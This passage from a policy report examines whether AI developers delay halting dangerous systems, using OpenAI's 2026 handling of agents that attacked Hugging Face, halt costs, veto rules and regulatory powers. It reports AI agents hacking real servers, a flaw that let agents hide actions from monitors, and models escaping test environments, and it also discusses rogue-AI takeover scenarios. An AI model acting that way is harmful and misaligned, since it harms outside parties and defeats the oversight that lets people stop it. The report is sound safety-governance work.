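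The day before that post, two outside groups reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. The groups were METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws. Hidden actions affect the second question of the test, because staff cannot know that they need to stop an agent if they can't see what it is doing.

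Halting AI workloads has become much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI said in November its Control Room system could stop any research workload within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If the system works as described, physical obstacles will rarely explain a long delay in future, so investigators can concentrate on what people knew and why they waited.

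In September, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, after the model had done worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model, whereas a company that simply put income first would have been tempted to release it and rely on its other safeguards. OpenAI can still improve the model and release it later.

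### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, it withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued partly from what would happen if one developer paused while others did not.

The pledge was a kind of fixed trigger, although "ability to control" is much harder to measure than containment pressure. Without it, Anthropic has to weigh what it would lose by pausing against the danger when it already has an expensive model to protect. Its argument has some force under the waiting rule, because a sacrifice is worth less if most of the danger remains, and one developer's pause does little about risks that every developer creates. But if one company's agents are breaking into other people's servers, that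 company can stop them whatever its competitors do. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Anthropic later delayed training a model, although it had not promised to do so. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended public releases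 of new ones.

The delay was also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion, so it could easily afford a delay but had many new shareholders to satisfy.

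There was no emergency, and so no delay for the four-part test to explain. Anthropic's decision is closer to shutting down a reactor when the authorities issue a tsunami warning. Commercial value may have influenced another measure announced the same day. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. That is the outlet's interpretation, but the difference does need explaining, because 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended.

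Executives at both companies now want limits that also apply to their competitors. Amodei says only a law can ensure everyone complies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. With an agreed limit, a developer that stopped would lose less ground to its competitors, but no agreement accompanied his proposal.

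### Real costs and late halts

The table applies the four-part test to OpenAI's main decisions. "Delay" is the time from the decision or event in the first column until OpenAI stopped the tests or models involved.

| Decision | Delay | Possible? | Need known? | Authority? | Did the asset's value cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the test continue on 27 June | 22 days, with a break of about two | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear | No evidence |
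| Restarting tests on 7 July | 12 days | Yes | Partly | Probably | Possibly, but no evidence |
| Stopping tests after the alert of 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | Yes | Increasingly | Unclear | No evidence |
| Shutting down the research model after 20 July | 3 to 9 days | Yes, once staff had found every copy | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Stopping the September run after the alert | About two and a half hours | Automatic shutdown failed | Probably | Yes | No evidence |

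A sympathetic observer can point out that OpenAI did much more than stop the agents responsible. It delayed its largest training run, slowed one flagship model and shelved the next. It had also halted a model before the public knew of any attack. According to its July 2026 post, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work for long periods, paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored access. OpenAI also began slowing Astra without any incident involving that model.

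The dates support the critics. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs 22 days after its staff first considered doing so, and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI's role would probably have become public anyway. OpenAI kept its commercial products running during the training pauses in August and September.

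The charge of lateness is well founded, but most of the delay seems to have come from failing to recognise the danger. The timing gives only weak support to the idea that public exposure forced the July halt, because an internal alert prompted it before OpenAI had connected its own problem with Hugging Face's. Exposure more plausibly influenced the later pauses, when OpenAI was under much closer scrutiny.

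The four-part test measures only delay, so it cannot show whether the halts were too limited. A developer can choose how many systems to stop and for how long, unlike a reactor operator deciding whether to inject seawater. An owner who wants to protect a valuable asset can therefore act promptly but make the halt too narrow or too short. In August, OpenAI kept some systems running, including the products that earn its income. An owner protecting its assets would do this, but so would a careful manager if those products were safe.

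### What only the developers know

METR and Redwood examined the July attack at OpenAI's invitation, without payment. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood, spent six days at the company, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

However, they looked mainly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The on-call decision of 27 June and the shutdown that began on 19 July fall outside those dates. Testing resumed on 7 July, within the period, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not confirm its timeline. The times in the table for June and July therefore rely on OpenAI's account.

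Motive is even harder to check. At Davis-Besse, investigators questioned the supervisor within days, and at Fukushima a recording preserved the remark about corrosion. OpenAI has published what its on-call staff advised on 27 June but not their reasons. The staff's messages would be important evidence of reluctance if anyone mentioned a release date, and publishing them would help to clear the company if nobody did.

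The best-documented incident may also be unrepresentative. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Its staff may have stopped the agents within minutes in some of those cases and noticed the activity only months later in others. Developers have an interest in publicising the cases they halted quickly, while attacks on well-known companies tend to become public even if the developer would rather they didn't.

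METR has called for independent investigation of the most serious incidents at AI companies, The Decoder reports, but it mainly asks why the models misbehaved. To find out why people let the models continue, investigators would need a wider mandate, with access to staff and their messages. Some of that evidence may emerge through the courts. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

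## What a halt to AI systems would sacrifice

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but kept the model. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. OpenAI lost some income and time, whereas a utility that floods a reactor with seawater may lose the reactor.

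Most halts to AI systems resemble the shelved release. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. It runs on chips in data centres, and stopping it normally damages neither the file nor the chips. A halt therefore usually sacrifices income, time and service to customers.

### From cutting off tools to destroying chips

A developer can choose between actions of very different severity. The table gives rough estimates of how long the technical work of restoring a system takes once someone has decided that it is safe. The decision itself can take weeks.

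| Action | What is lost | How it comes back | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a model's access to tools | Tasks that need the internet, code or other software | Within minutes | Customers whose agents stop working |
| Suspending a model | All use of that model | Within hours | Customers and the developer |
| Stopping a training run | Time, and any computing since the last saved copy | Hours to days | The developer |
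| Powering down a data centre | Everything running there | Days, after an orderly shutdown | The developer, the building's owner and any other tenants |
| Destroying weights or hardware | The model or the chips | Months or longer, at great expense | The owner, its lenders and its insurers |

Cutting tool access sacrifices the least of any of these actions and often removes most of the immediate danger, because an agent without a network connection cannot break into another company's systems. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to AI incidents, lists other partial measures, such as blocking particular users or limiting the number of prompts. A developer could also keep serving only a few customers that it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. None of these measures works for a model whose weights the public can download, since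 anyone with a copy can keep running it.

Stopping a training run usually wastes little computing, because developers save copies of the weights as training proceeds. If the latest copy is an hour old, they lose an hour of training. They lose more if the training has gone wrong. A model that has learned to break out of its test environment will still be able to do so when training resumes from the latest copy, so the developer may have to return to a much earlier copy and discard weeks of work.

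Powering down a data centre adds little safety if staff can stop the dangerous job directly. A full shutdown makes sense when they have lost control of the software or cannot tell which machines the model is using, but it also cuts off any other customers who rent computing there.

Destroying weights or hardware is the only measure that closely resembles seawater injection. It is seldom the most urgent one, because a model does no harm while it stays in locked storage. OpenAI stored its research model after the Hugging Face attack. Deleting it would have prevented theft or careless reuse, but would also have destroyed evidence about why the model behaved as it did.

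### The price of a day

A developer with annual revenue of 40 billion dollars, a plausible figure for a market leader in 2026, takes in about 110 million a day. If it cut off all its customers, it would take about 18 days to lose 2 billion dollars of revenue, the value of the hypothetical plant in the waiting rule. The immediate loss would probably be smaller, since many customers pay by the month and some would catch up on postponed work once service resumed.

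Stopping only training preserves that revenue but may leave expensive chips idle. Suppose a data centre contains $30 billion of chips and other equipment that will be obsolete in five years. Each idle day wastes about $16 million of the equipment's value, or about $180 million over eleven days, the longest reported length of OpenAI's September pause. If the site draws a gigawatt and electricity costs $60 a megawatt-hour, switching everything off saves only about $1.4 million a day. The developer can reduce the waste by using the chips for other work, such as serving customers.

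A late release may cost a company more than idle chips do. If a new model would add 10 billion dollars a year to revenue, launching it six weeks late would lose about 1.2 billion dollars in revenue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, but does not estimate the cost of the delay.

Customers' losses are harder to estimate. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from its network, and many ChatGPT users got error messages for more than ten hours. The outage lasted that long even though the update destroyed nothing, so a halt that is reversible in principle can still be slow to reverse.

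Users may also object to losing a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI was not responding to an emergency when it withdrew GPT-4o, and its customers had a newer model to use instead. The episode is only indirect evidence about a safety halt, but it shows that a developer may quickly reverse a withdrawal when users complain.

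### The waiting rule for a halt

Under the waiting rule, a developer should delay a halt only if h/(1 − h) is less than qC/L. Suppose staff receive a warning that a model may be attacking other companies. They think there is an even chance of fixing the problem without a halt. A complete one-day halt would cost 110 million dollars, and the possible further loss is 100 billion dollars.

The limit on h is then 0.5 × 0.11/100, or about 0.055%. Staff should stop the model if the risk of disaster while they wait is more than about 1 in 1,800. For the 2-billion-dollar plant, with the same q and L, the limit was about 1%, or 18 times as high.

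A temporary halt can also be reversed, an advantage not included in the formula. Once seawater is in a reactor, repairing the freshwater supply can't prevent salt damage. Staff who halt a model can keep investigating and restart it if they find a false alarm. Keeping options open was the argument for waiting at the reactor, but halting a model keeps most of the developer's options open.

A strict limit could still cause an unreasonable number of stops. If one alarm a week triggered a complete one-day halt, the developer would lose about a seventh of its annual revenue. It would do better to stop only the suspicious job, if its monitoring can identify which job that is.

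### Why developers might be more reluctant

The daily figure leaves out customers who do not return after the halt. If one customer in twenty moved to a competitor for a year, the developer would lose 2 billion dollars, as much as the plant's owner, and the limit on h would return to about 1%. O'Brien and colleagues raised this concern, pointing out that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on a model and that careful developers may fall behind careless ones.

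Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about the whole industry in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She questioned whether the public could trust companies to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck". Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. The company wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, beginning with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

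When one AI developer halts, its competitors may have less to lose by halting too, although a company that is behind could instead treat the halt as a chance to catch up. Zvi argued that OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic with a clear lead, which made it easier for Anthropic to hold back its own next models. A utility has less to fear from competitors, because flooding one reactor does not help them build better ones.

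Warning signs may also be less clear than a pressure reading. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, humans are likely to lose control of AI gradually rather than all at once, which would leave no obvious moment to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which players advised the US government during a crisis involving robots. The players needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could choose a response.

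Uncertainty contributed to the delay in stopping OpenAI's September run. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop's failure caused confusion about whether the run should have ended at all. Staff who are unsure whether to stop a run fail the second question of the four-part test, so this delay is not good evidence of reluctance. However, uncertainty would give a reluctant manager a respectable reason to wait, as a stuck gauge would in a control room.

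Most of the losses from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the developer. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes that might kill several million people, and no company could pay for the damage. If the developer in the example counted only 10 billion dollars of the possible 100 billion in losses, its limit on h would rise tenfold, to about 0.55%. Nuclear accidents create the same problem, but a reactor is in one place, while a faulty model may be in use at thousands of companies at once.

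Dependence on the system could be the hardest reason to judge. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to rely on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models built into many other products, and warned that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, describes AI agents becoming part of complex economic, technical and social systems.

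A manager who keeps a model running because a hospital needs it is acting out of concern for safety, much like the officials who postponed venting until residents had left. A manager who keeps it running to avoid losing the hospital's subscription is reluctant in this report's sense. Both could make the same decision and give the same public explanation. If the hospital had arranged to switch to an older model or to human staff, it would be easier to tell the managers apart, because the first would no longer have a reason to wait but the second still would.

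### Why they might be less reluctant

A developer can practise a halt on the real system by stopping a training run, timing the response, and restarting from a saved copy, with only a little computing lost. A reactor crew can rehearse using seawater only in a simulator or with the final valve closed. Repeated practice would reveal faults such as the failed automatic stop, and might also make managers less likely to see a halt as an admission of disaster.

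OpenAI's Control Room system makes halts easier still. The Insider reports that a model needs the system's permission before producing each answer, and according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system fails. Models therefore halt by default, and nobody has to take the blame for ordering it. But a fault in this one program can interrupt a lot of work needlessly.

Halts can also be selective. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, while many other jobs stayed paused. This let researchers work on the cause of the halt while it continued, so the company could benefit from the pause.

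These advantages make a halt easy to end as well as to order. A utility has no reason to rush to remove salt water from a ruined reactor, but each day of an AI halt costs money that a restart would save. Reluctance might therefore lead less to a delay in ordering the halt than to a decision to lift it too soon. OpenAI restarted cyber tests too soon in July, two days after an intrusion, although there is no evidence that it did so for financial reasons.

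Short, narrow halts are easy to reverse, which is a strong reason to expect developers to order them promptly. Longer halts are harder to reverse, since customers and technical leads may not return when the service does. A developer may therefore stop a suspicious job at once but resist pausing the training of its main model for three months.

### Who could order a halt inside a company

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers decide in advance what would trigger each restriction. If someone had clearly used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the company would call an emergency meeting and move most users to an older model. A security team would watch for such evidence and pass serious cases to the chief information security officer.

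One proposal leaves each developer to decide who has the final say over halting an AI system, but suggests sharing the power to stop it. At Toyota, for example, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it. The proposal also recommends automatic action where people would be too slow, and contracts that expressly allow a developer to cut off its customers' access. These clauses would reduce the legal cost of a halt, though customers could still leave.

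OpenAI's current proposals are stricter because they require a reason to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used by aviation and nuclear companies. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI.

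In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese business journalist 卜 explains who could stop a training run. A member of another team writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and each can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

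Letting each leader veto a run helps if leaders differ in their caution. Suppose three leaders review a dangerous run, and each has a 60% chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will stop it. If each also has a 5% chance of vetoing a safe run, the three together will stop about 14% of safe runs. But they all work for the same company, so pressure to release a model could influence all of them at once, which would make the benefit much smaller.

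OpenAI also wants responsibility for safety to count in the performance reviews of the leaders in charge of training. This could make them less reluctant to halt a dangerous run, because letting it continue could hurt their reviews. But they would still benefit from a successful model, and a bonus for finishing on time could easily outweigh a warning about a risk that never materialises.

Under the guidelines, a run pauses automatically, without a vote, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone might not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for checking serious alerts covers this gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a dangerous run could last about an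 hour even if everyone followed the rules.

OpenAI was still putting the safety-case guidelines into practice when it published them. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Board members are further from the daily competition than the research staff are, but they depend heavily on what the company tells them.

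### Regulators and governments

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* gives the condition only as "where necessary and appropriate". By contrast, the Commission can ask for measures that reduce a risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU.

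The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of 40 billion dollars could be fined up to 1.2 billion dollars, about eleven days' revenue.

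This power counters reluctance because the Commission loses no revenue when a model leaves the market. Evaluation and dialogue take time, so the power suits a danger that develops over weeks better than an attack in progress. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so a power that concerns models on the market would probably have done little about it.

In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should establish "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that this approach has much in common with the safety policies of leading developers, which test models for dangerous abilities before release and plan stronger measures for each higher level of danger. Preparing these measures in advance would spare officials from inventing them during a crisis.

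All these rules assume that someone can still stop the model. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. His framework covers containing the system, ending the threat and preparing institutions to withstand the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), puts more weight on the period before an emergency. Among other measures, it recommends strong safety cultures and systems that are secure by design, and it holds both governments and developers responsible for them.

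The most drastic ways to stop an AI would destroy far more than a reactor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers responses to an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people or to the survival of governments. The three options it examines are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. In principle, a government could order any of these quickly and without the agreement of others.

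Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarizes a study that considered ways to halt AI systems and found none of them reliable. An electromagnetic pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, and the internet is so widely distributed that shutting it down completely is nearly impossible. Even a partial shutdown would do enormous economic damage, much of it in countries that had no part in the decision.

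A government facing that choice would have much better reasons to hesitate than a developer deciding whether to suspend a model for a day. Many of the action's effects would be irreversible, it might fail, and officials might not be sure that an AI was responsible. In the waiting rule, C would be immense and would include other people's losses as well as the government's own. But waiting could also be disastrous, because a system that was still copying itself would become harder to stop every hour.
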